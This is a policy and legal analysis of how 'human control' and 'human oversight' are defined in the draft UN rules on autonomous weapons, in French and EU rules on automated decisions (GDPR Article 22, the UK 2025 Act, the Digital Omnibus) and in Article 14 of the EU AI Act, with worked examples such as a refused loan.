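A change of word order may matter more than that deletion. In December the phrase was "human judgement and control". On the last day Turkey's delegate called it "control and human judgment", and the chair used the same order the following week. If the report uses that order, "human" describes only the judgement, and a government could argue that software may supply the control. Human Rights Watch paraphrases the requirement as "human control and judgment", which is presumably what most delegations thought they were accepting. A future drafter should still put "human" back in front of both nouns.

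The definition of the weapons, which determines when every duty in the text applies, also changed. Aurel Sari examines the change in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts described an "integrated" or "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology. The final report covers any combination "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. The chair said that the new wording has the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. The old wording would have excluded a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery able to fire without that data. Under the new wording, a sensor in a military network could arguably become part of an autonomous weapon simply because it can supply one with data, and a state might then have to review the sensor's legality.

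The definition also has an exception that narrows it. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record just before the final round that the expert group understood "specific group of targets" to mean a group that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that attacks only such a group apparently falls outside the definition. If personnel choose only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon finds the individual targets itself, the definition still covers it. The expression closely resembles one in Directive 3000.09, which classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The chair named no source, but the match is unusual enough to make borrowing likely. The distinction mainly determines which weapons need senior review under the directive, whereas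 in the expert group's report it helps determine which weapons the rules cover.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia supports a narrow text, arguing that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance, but that states should choose its specific forms and methods themselves. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm from armed conflict.

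The United States argues that legal duties fall on people, so a commander who uses an autonomous weapon remains responsible for what it does. In its 2020 statement, the U.S. government warned that treating machines as if they were agents could wrongly suggest that humans are less responsible than before. The United States has also proposed written rules. Reaching Critical Will lists draft articles that the country submitted with ten other states in 2025, which contain prohibitions and other measures based on humanitarian law.

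Turkey had already denied that the words create a new legal standard, and on the last day it added narrower reservations. It said the measure on mission parameters leaves room for autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits that a human has authorised beforehand. It also insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

Under the consensus rule, a more exact text would also have given more governments a reason to block it. Portugal's delegate reminded the other delegates that they were not negotiating a treaty and could be somewhat flexible. Even the critics partly accepted this reasoning. The ICRC had endorsed the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Human Rights Watch said the same of the weaker final report.

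Roff and Moyes's paper already contains the critics' best answer, which is that requiring weapons to comply with the law is not enough if states can reinterpret the law's terms to suit the weapons. The American argument about responsibility is sound, since existing law makes a commander responsible for an attack. But the law does not settle whether the drone's week over the front line was one attack or forty.

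Russia's position is weaker because, if every state may choose its own forms of control, other states can almost never show that a state has none. Austria raised a similar concern when it warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

The ICRC wants rules that go beyond existing law, above all a ban on weapons that a person's presence can trigger. Campaigners also want to change the legal status of measures already in the December draft. Under that draft, states "should" carry out testing, training and safeguards against automation bias "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked for that last phrase to be deleted because it marks the measures that follow it as not legally required.

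The bargaining is some evidence that these words add something, because governments seldom spend the last night of talks in Geneva removing terms they consider empty. The states that objected to predictability and traceability probably thought that somebody might one day hold them to those terms.

### What the November mandate leaves open

Support for a treaty grew quickly during the autumn. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. In September, Human Rights Watch put the figure at 76, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. By the end of the November conference, nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on binding rules, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, so majority support could not decide the matter. The two-year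 mandate of 21 November leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

That is still undecided. These are the answers to the seven questions for the Pentagon's rule, the campaigners' proposal and the text that states adopted in September.

| Question | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control, 2013–2016 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The US Department of Defense | Nobody; it was a proposal to states | Nobody beyond their existing obligations, at least for now |
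| Whom does it protect? | Anyone whom an unintended strike might hit | Civilians above all | Those whom the law of armed conflict protects |
| What triggers the duty? | Developing or using a weapon with autonomous functions | Each individual attack | A weapon's capability to select and engage targets, with loss of life, without human intervention |
| What must the duty holder do? | Design for "appropriate" human judgment | Have a person judge and order each attack | Exercise control and human judgement through listed measures |
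| What proof must it give? | Test results and, for most autonomous weapons, two senior reviews | Technology that users can understand, and an identifiable person in charge | Legal reviews, under each state's own obligations |
| Who checks? | The department itself | Left open | Each state itself |
| What follows a breach? | Officials can refuse approval | Sanctions in proportion to the wrong and the harm | Whatever existing law provides |

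Making the instrument binding would change the first answer and perhaps the last. It would not by itself create an outside check, because a treaty can require a state to control its weapons and still let the state certify its own compliance. The Pentagon's directive currently requires more proof from American weapons developers than the expert group's report requires from anyone. Delegates drafting the new instrument could start by including the realistic testing and two approvals that the directive already requires.

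## Human intervention in automated decisions about people

A scandal about government files led to the French restriction on automated decisions, about 35 years before the campaign for human control over weapons began. Some of the restriction's wording remains in EU law.

### From a French ban to a European right

In the 1970s the French government planned a database called SAFARI, which would have linked its files on each citizen through a single identifier. A news report exposed the plan, and the dispute led to a data protection law. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reproduces the drafts of that law and of the European rules that followed.

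The government's 1976 draft barred courts and administrative bodies from using automated processing as the "sole basis" (*seul fondement*) for a decision that assessed a person's conduct. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions, such as those made by banks and employers. For courts, it removed the word "sole", so a judge could not base a decision even partly on such processing. Parliament also narrowed the rule by limiting it, in Article 2 of the 1978 Act, to processing that defined a person's "profile or personality".

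The parliamentary report on the bill mentioned "crime coefficients" in the United States, an early form of scoring offenders. It acknowledged that people also make bad decisions, but warned that officials could use the computer to avoid answering for theirs, which it called a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

Few other countries copied the idea at first. The data protection laws of Hesse and West Germany had no such rule, and neither did the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first data protection treaty. In 1990 the European Commission proposed a directive that would give people a right not to be subject to any official or private decision "involving an assessment of his conduct" if automatic processing was its "sole basis". This is nearly a translation of the French sentence, and the wording is so odd that the Commission almost certainly borrowed it.

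The borrowed sentence no longer mentioned courts, and a ban on certain decisions had become a right belonging to the person affected. Djeffal describes the 1990 proposal as a general prohibition like the French one, but it is already worded as a right. The difference matters because if the rule applies only when somebody invokes it, a company can automate its decisions and hope that few people complain.

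Article 15 of the EU's Directive 95/46, adopted in 1995, covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Unlike the French ban, it allowed exceptions. A company could automate a decision about a contract, and a law could authorise other automated decisions, provided that safeguards protected the person's interests.

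Legislators argued over those safeguards for more than twenty years, and the human being entered the list late.

| Version | What the person could demand |
|---|---|
| European Parliament, 1992 | To know and challenge "the information and arguments used" |
| Commission, 1992 | Safeguards that "must include" a chance to defend one's point of view |
| Directive, 1995 | Safeguards "such as" a chance to put one's point of view |
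| Commission, 2012 | Safeguards "such as the right to obtain human intervention" |
| European Parliament, 2014 | "Human assessment" and an explanation of the decision |
| GDPR, 2016 | "At least" human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a way to contest the decision |

Parliament's 1992 amendment probably also came from France, since Article 3 of the 1978 Act had already given people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used against them. Changing "must include" to "such as" weakened the directive before it became law. Article 22 of the GDPR reversed that change by using "at least", and added explicit consent as a third exception. It also dropped the condition that the decision must evaluate personal aspects, so it covers any solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects.

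The final text, adopted in 2016, gave Parliament less than it wanted on two points. It mentions the explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides the interpretation of an EU law but is not binding. It also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while Parliament had wanted "solely or predominantly".

France's wording also reached Africa. Senegal's 2008 law and Morocco's 2009 law both keep the French distinction between court decisions and all others. Morocco's law adds that a contract decision does not count as solely automated if the person had an opportunity to comment. A bank there could therefore leave every loan refusal to software and stay outside the rule, as long as it let applicants comment.

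### The trouble with "solely"

The GDPR has no such legal fiction, but a company can try to get the same result by adding an employee to the process. Suppose a bank clerk confirms 300 automated refusals a day, spending a minute on each. Because a person took part in every decision, the bank can argue that none of them was solely automated. If that argument succeeded, the applicants would have no right under Article 22 to have a person reconsider their refusals.

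In its 1992 explanation of the draft directive, the Commission warned that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", to which a human decision-maker may attach too much weight. This tendency to rely too much on what a system suggests is called automation bias. But a clerk who defers to the computer has still taken part in the decision, so on a literal reading the rule does not cover the case its drafters described.

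The EU's national data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, responded by interpreting "solely" broadly. In guidelines finished in 2018, they wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

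A Dutch court applied much the same test in the case of four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that, for three of the drivers, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The court in effect made the company prove what its reviewers could do, which would be hard if they had only a minute per case.

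Some lawyers reject this approach because they think a person who signs a decision is accountable for it, however little thought they gave it, and that the law should not treat the signature as worthless. Their view keeps responsibility clear, but it does little for the applicant, who needs somebody to reconsider her case.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, whose scores banks use to judge how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had produced the score, and SCHUFA disclosed only the general outline. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision.

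The court's main reason was that dividing the work between two companies would have defeated the rule, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would have owed the applicant nothing. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so it is still uncertain whether a bank that overrides one score in five relies strongly on the scores.

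The same judgment settled the old dispute over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right. The court held that it is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This interpretation returns the law on this point to the French position of 1978, although the exceptions to Article 22 remain.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice granted much of the right to an explanation that the European Parliament had failed to secure. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could help. If the credit agency claims that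 the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

This right comes from the GDPR's rules on access to one's data. The court linked it to Article 22, because people can hardly contest a decision they do not understand.

Djeffal would require still more under Article 22, because he reads its phrase "suitable measures" as a duty to design the whole system around people's rights, with the three listed safeguards as a minimum. He also denies that explanation is always the best protection. If a tax office explained how its software selects returns for fraud checks, cheats could learn to avoid them, and independent oversight might protect taxpayers better. His reading fits the article's words "at least", and it would make companies think about errors before anyone complains. But it lets companies choose the measures, and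 a regulator would find it harder to punish a badly chosen measure than a missing right of appeal.

Drafters can avoid this weak point more simply by leaving out the word "solely". The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing. Under that wording, a bank can't avoid the right by having a clerk hurriedly review the decision.

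### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling (the automated evaluation of a person) produced the decision.

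The phrase closely resembles the weapons campaigners' "meaningful human control". The dates would allow borrowing, but little else supports it. The Act does not cite the weapons debate, and its drafters had a much nearer source in the regulators' 2018 guidelines, which already required meaningful oversight by someone able to change the decision. Those regulators could have taken "meaningful" from the weapons debate, but more probably they used an ordinary word already in the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions. No borrowing has been shown, so it would be a mistake to say that Britain lost duties attached to the weapons phrase.

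The two phrases also have opposite effects. The campaigners' proposal would require states to provide meaningful control, whereas under the British Act, meaningful involvement exempts a company from the special rules on automated decisions. For most decisions, the Act does not require anyone to provide that involvement in advance.

The British Act makes a larger change to the restriction itself. Under the GDPR, a company may let software alone make a significant decision about someone only if this is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The British Act keeps a similar restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other decisions, a company can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. But it must tell people about the decision and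 let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The British government argued, probably correctly, that the old rule was unclear and discouraged organisations from automating decisions even where the public would benefit. Digital rights groups replied, probably also correctly, that the reform shifts the work of noticing and challenging bad decisions onto individuals.

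Another advantage of the reform is that it gives companies less reason to hire a token reviewer and call the decision human. They have a strong reason to do this when automation is generally forbidden. Once they may automate openly, they gain less from the pretence, although they can still use it to avoid the safeguards.

A less visible provision, which could matter more in the long run, lets ministers make regulations declaring that certain kinds of human involvement are or are not meaningful. The regulations need Parliament's approval, but they could change who receives the safeguards without amending the definition. A drafter who compared only the definitions in two versions of the Act would miss such a change.

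### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, reproduces the Commission's wording, under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies.

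This reads like a permission, whereas the current article opens with a right. The change in substance is smaller than it looks, because "only where" still forbids everything outside the exceptions, and any person can complain about a breach of the GDPR. The Commission made a more important change to the contract exception, adding that a decision could be "necessary" for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

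At present, as Turki explains, the fact that a human could have made a decision equally well can count against a company that automated it. Under the Commission's wording, that argument would no longer be enough by itself. Under the accompanying recital, a company should choose the less intrusive option when several "equally effective automated processing solutions" exist. The comparison would then cover only automated options, leaving out the human alternative.

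The proposal also seems to contain a drafting error. It replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with one but left the third unchanged. The third paragraph grants a right to human intervention in the cases listed in points (a) and (c) of paragraph 2, and those points would no longer exist. A court would probably have repaired the reference, but the right to a human reviewer would have depended on the court doing so.

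Supporters argue that the change would increase certainty and cut costs. According to Turki, the Commission estimates that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Business lobbyists particularly welcomed the clarification on automated decisions, because they think regulators have interpreted Article 22 too broadly. Their view has some merit. If "necessary" means that no human could do the job, hardly any loan decision qualifies, because clerks made them all before computers existed.

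More than 100 civil society organisations opposed the package. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, writing for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the package's amendments to four workplace cases that had ended in successful claims or enforcement. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position against its drivers because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary to perform its contracts with them.

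The study comes from the trade union side and is about how cases would have gone under a law that did not exist. Its reasoning on the Uber case is plausible, but the amendment would not have changed the meaning of "solely", so the court could still have found that Uber's reviewers did too little. The amendment would have given Uber a better argument at the next step, where it had to justify automating the decision. Even if that argument had succeeded, Uber would still have had to give the drivers human intervention on request.

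A second amendment could matter as much to people like these drivers. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute. Such requests are often the only way workers and borrowers can learn how an automated decision was made. The Council's drafts have moved to a narrower test that requires the company to demonstrate an "abusive intention".

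The Council, which represents the member states, has considered several versions of Article 22. The first, from February 2026, appeared to drop the restructuring, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this.

The Council of the EU returned to the subject in April. Its *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) describes a new version of Article 22 that several governments had requested. The new version keeps the prohibition and the individual right, and a recital states that a decision need not be one that only software could take. The Council of the EU's version of 21 May (2026) again opens the article with the right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. It also repairs the broken reference by restating the right to human intervention in full. It is less clear whether the Commission's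 "regardless" phrase stayed in the article, because struck-out words look the same as surviving ones in the circulated copy.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency note* (2026), from June, gives the chair's reasons. Many governments had complained that the Commission provided no impact assessment, and many thought simplification should not revise the GDPR's core principles. The note lists the simplifications that the Council's text would bring, and automated decisions are not among them.

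Moving the clarification into a recital did not fully satisfy either camp. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a critique from supporters of reform, objected that most of the remaining GDPR changes had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance, which lack the binding force of an article. Opponents still have reason to worry, because courts often consult recitals when the meaning of a word such as "necessary" is in dispute.

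The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Parliament was still discussing the file in mid-November, and it has many amendments to consider. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and electronic privacy alone. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

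### One refused loan under four laws

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €5,000. The bank's software scores her payment history and refuses her within seconds. No employee sees the application, and the software uses no sensitive data.

The French Act of 1978 would have forbidden this refusal, assuming that a credit score defines a "profile". The ban had no exceptions, so the bank could not have relied on a contract or her consent. An employee would have had to decide, but the Act did not define how much that employee had to do, so a clerk who glanced at the score might have been enough.

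Under the 1995 directive, the bank could probably have automated the refusal. The rule on automated decisions clearly applied, since the directive listed creditworthiness as an example, but so did the exception for contracts. Because the bank had turned her down, it had to provide suitable safeguards, such as a way for her to put her point of view. The directive did not expressly require a person to read what she wrote. Her rights would have depended on how her country had written the directive into national law.

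Under the GDPR, the bank must first show that one of the exceptions covers the refusal. Usually it will argue that automation is necessary for entering into the contract, or that the applicant explicitly consented. She can then demand that a person with real authority review her case, and she can give her view, contest the result and ask how the software reached its answer. If the score came from an outside agency and the bank drew strongly on it, the agency's score is itself a decision under Article 22.

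Under the British Act, the bank needs no special exception. It must tell her about the decision, and she can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the refusal. If a clerk was meaningfully involved from the start, these safeguards do not apply, though she keeps her ordinary data protection rights. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it, so she might have no such claim against an outside agency.

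None of the four laws entitles her to the loan. A reviewer who considers everything properly can still refuse her.

| Question | France, 1978 | EU directive, 1995 | GDPR, with its case law | UK, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Courts, public authorities and private bodies | Member states, which had to bind organisations through national law | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, including some scoring agencies | Organisations that decide how to use personal data |
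| Whom does it protect? | People whose conduct a decision assesses | People whom software evaluates | Anyone whom the decision significantly affects | Anyone whom the decision significantly affects |
| What triggers the duty? | A decision based solely on an automated profile; for courts, even partly | A significant decision based solely on automated evaluation | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | A significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" |
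| What must the duty holder do? | Refrain from such decisions | Refrain unless an exception applies, and provide safeguards | Refrain unless an exception applies; usually offer human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest | Inform people and offer representations, human intervention and a way to contest; stricter limits for sensitive data |
| What proof must it give? | None in Article 2 | None in Article 15 | Evidence of compliance, and an intelligible explanation on request | Evidence of compliance, and information about the decision |
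| Who checks? | A new data protection authority, and the courts | National authorities and courts | National authorities and courts, with the EU's Court of Justice on interpretation | The UK data protection regulator and the courts |
| What follows a breach? | No penalty in Article 2 | Whatever national law provided, including compensation | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and compensation | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and compensation |

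## Human oversight as a product requirement

The software that refused the woman's loan is also a high-risk product under the AI Act, because the Act lists credit scoring as a sensitive use. *Article 14* therefore requires the software's provider to design it for human oversight.

### From three loops to one article

The requirement began with the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). The European Commission set up this independent group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Its 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in a 2019 newspaper article that only four members were ethicists and that industry dominated the group.

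AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) went out for public comment that December. The final guidelines followed in April 2019 with seven requirements, the first of which was "human agency and oversight". As ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* summarises them, organisations could achieve oversight in three ways, which the guidelines defined roughly as follows:

- human-in-the-loop: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable
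- human-on-the-loop: people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation
- human-in-command: people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, if at all

The group's first definition is looser than the engineers' because it would cover bank clerks who could review any refusal before it goes out but never do.

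The guidelines also stated that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 gave examples of human oversight. Only a human could refuse an application for social security benefits. Software could refuse a credit card application by itself if a human could review the refusal afterwards. A driverless car would have a stop button, and would also stop by itself when its sensors became unreliable. The first two examples would have protected individual applicants, but the bill included neither.

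When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it stated that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines. It is therefore fair to compare Article 14 with the guidelines to see which of their duties it left out.

| Version | What it required of oversight | What it offered the affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Group, 2019 | One of three arrangements, with more testing where oversight is weak | No enforceable right |
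| White Paper, 2020 | Approval, later review, live monitoring or built-in limits, depending on the use | Human review in some examples |
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Overseers who "fully understand" the system and can override or stop it | No human review or explanation |
| Council, 2022 | Overseers who "understand" it; users must assign competent people | No human review or explanation |
| Parliament, 2023 | Overseers who "sufficiently understand" it, with training, authority and resources | An explanation |
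| AI Act, 2024 | Overseers who "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limits | An explanation |

Dropping "fully" was probably sensible. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, and regulators are more likely to ignore a duty that no provider can meet.

The three loop terms disappeared in 2021 and did not return. The final text replaced the rule of compensation with a loosely related provision, under which oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This calls for more oversight of riskier systems but does not address systems that people can hardly oversee, for which the Expert Group had wanted more testing. The Act requires testing of every high-risk system but does not expressly tie the amount of testing to how weak the oversight is.

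The purpose of oversight also changed. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the 2019 guidelines connected oversight with human autonomy, whereas Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A person should be involved even when she adds nothing to accuracy if the aim is autonomy, but oversight meant to reduce risk has to make a difference to the results, and somebody can check whether it does.

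Parliament tried to apply the Expert Group's principles, including oversight, to all AI systems. The final Act mentions them in a recital, which is not legally binding.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed its application to December 2027 at the earliest. Three other changes affect what the article will achieve. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it may limit certain requirements, potentially including Article 14, for AI in products such as toys and lifts, if the law on those products already gives equivalent protection. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules instead. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, only to "support the development"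 of that knowledge.

The first two changes move a duty from one law to another, and whether anything is lost depends on how strictly the Commission tests equivalence. The third clearly weakens the requirements, though Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have training.

### What product law changed

Product law starts from the fact that a manufacturer cannot supervise every machine it sells. The AI Act therefore treats making a system possible to oversee and actually overseeing it as separate duties.

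The first duty falls on the provider, which must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The system must enable the person overseeing it to understand its relevant limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

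The deployer has the second duty. Article 26, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Commission's proposal had no such rule; the Council and Parliament each added one. But the article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. It sets no minimum time per case and no maximum workload, so a clerk who reviews 300 refusals a day might still count as an overseer if she has been trained and can overrule the system.

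The instructions for use could close this gap. Deployers must follow them, so an instruction such as "allow ten minutes for each refusal" would give regulators something to enforce. But it would also make the product more expensive to run than a competitor's, so providers will probably write vaguer instructions.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act names automation bias only among the provider's obligations, as product safety law would suggest. But psychologists have linked the bias to workload, fatigue, training and accountability as well as to screen design, and the deployer controls most of these. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must address the causes they control. Their reading is plausible, but the Act would have been clearer if it had mentioned automation bias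 in both articles.

None of this gives the loan applicant a human reviewer, but she is entitled to notice. Article 26(11) of the Act requires a deployer to inform people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* classes this as a right of the user or data subject. The Act also lets her complain to a market surveillance authority.

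Article 86 goes furthest by letting her obtain from the bank a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and if EU law does not already give her the same right. Parliament added the article in 2023, and the Commission's 2021 proposal had no equivalent.

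Article 86 of the AI Act will probably be most useful when a clerk took the final decision. The GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply in those cases, but Article 86 does, because it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output. However, it provides only an explanation. An applicant who learns that the software confused her with somebody else has to rely on another law to get the refusal changed.

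Article 14 itself requires a person to confirm a system's output before the deployer acts on it in just one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another biometric feature, at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority must first confirm the match separately. A recital allows one of them to be the person operating the system, and accepts an automatic log as a record of the checks.

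The two-person check has a large exception: it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are the most likely users of such systems, so the strictest human check in the Act may apply mostly to organisations that rarely use them. The Council, which represents the national governments that run those forces, wrote the exception into its version of the Act.

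### Who decides what "effectively" means

The central requirement of Article 14 is that people can oversee a system "effectively", but the Act does not define the word. EU product law normally leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical documents written by European standards bodies. Following these standards is voluntary, but the authorities presume that a company that follows them complies with the law.

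The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. The standards were still late in July 2026, when the European Union gave the delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the same reason in its account of the June vote, when Parliament passed the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

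Other documents partly fill the gap. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization was developing guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105 (Corrêa et al.), but following it would not by itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a *Human oversight guideline* based on the 2024 text of the Act. The guideline is useful to companies but does not bind courts.

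Without a standard, the provider's own interpretation of "effectively" matters a great deal, because the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for credit scoring and most other uses on the Act's list. It would decide what effective oversight of its product means, conclude that the product allows such oversight, and apply the CE mark. An authority might review that reasoning years later.

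*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set clear standards for when overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system well enough. Awareness is a state of mind, so an inspector cannot measure it the way they can measure how fast a lift stops. A reviewer may know that people trust computers too much and still trust the system she oversees too much.

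Laux and Ruschemeier examine how anyone could prove a breach. One bad decision would not be enough, because the reviewer may simply have made a mistake, and re-creating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to depend on psychologists, who could study the training material or check time stamps for signs of inattention. Logs would therefore be the most valuable evidence, so a careless deployer has little reason to keep more detailed logs than the law requires.

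Even an expert needs to know what the right decision would have been to identify automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software that selects job candidates. Its provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software misses the provider's threshold by one person. An overseer might reasonably let the result stand, and a court applying discrimination law would not be bound by the 80% figure. It would be very difficult to show that automation bias, rather than judgement, explained the overseer's choice.

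They also warn that providers may reduce the awareness duty to a notice in the manual. In their view, the word "effectively" rules this out, because a measure nobody has tested cannot count as effective. They want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would at least let the requirement improve as the evidence does.

### Being in the decision and overseeing it

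The Expert Group used its loop terms to describe where a person stands. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose asking what would happen without that person. This question leads them to the engineers' distinction between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. They compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch.

A gate and a switch can look similar on the screen. A computer with a gate waits for approval before acting, while one with a switch might allow ten seconds for a veto and then act. Engineers' scales of automation treat these as neighbouring steps, but if the person falls asleep, only the computer with the switch will act.

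Baum and Laux argue that oversight depends on the power to intervene rather than on a required approval. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system, and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A clerk who must click "approve" on every refusal, but does so without thinking, doesn't meet this definition. A trained team that watches the pattern of refusals and can suspend the software may protect applicants better, even though nobody on the team approves individual decisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act could therefore give stronger protection than the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, which on its face depends only on whether a human took part.

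One person can be both a gate and a switch. A driver, for example, may have to choose the destination (gate) and watch the automated steering (switch). Baum and Laux think this combination creates conflicts of interest and encourages automation bias, because someone who works with a system all day loses the distance needed to judge it. They recommend adding an independent overseer at a higher level or, where the roles cannot be separated, designing the system to show the reviewer when her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

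The distinction is useful, but the Act does not follow it consistently. Its article on human oversight includes a gate, the two-person check on biometric matches. The article also specifically covers automation bias in systems that recommend decisions to people, where the overseer will often be the clerk who decides. Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the Act's own terms. Their contrast with the GDPR is also weaker in practice, since regulators and the Dutch court in the Uber case already expect a reviewer to have real authority.

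Gates can give people very different amounts of influence. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the example of a route planner that may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult her throughout. They call the first arrangement trivial monitoring, because the driver can stop the process but cannot otherwise affect the result, and they expect fatigue, automation bias and lack of courage to be particularly common there. A stop button alone gives a person no more influence than this. Consulting the driver throughout gives her the most influence, but makes it harder to establish afterwards whether she or the software was responsible for a bad route.

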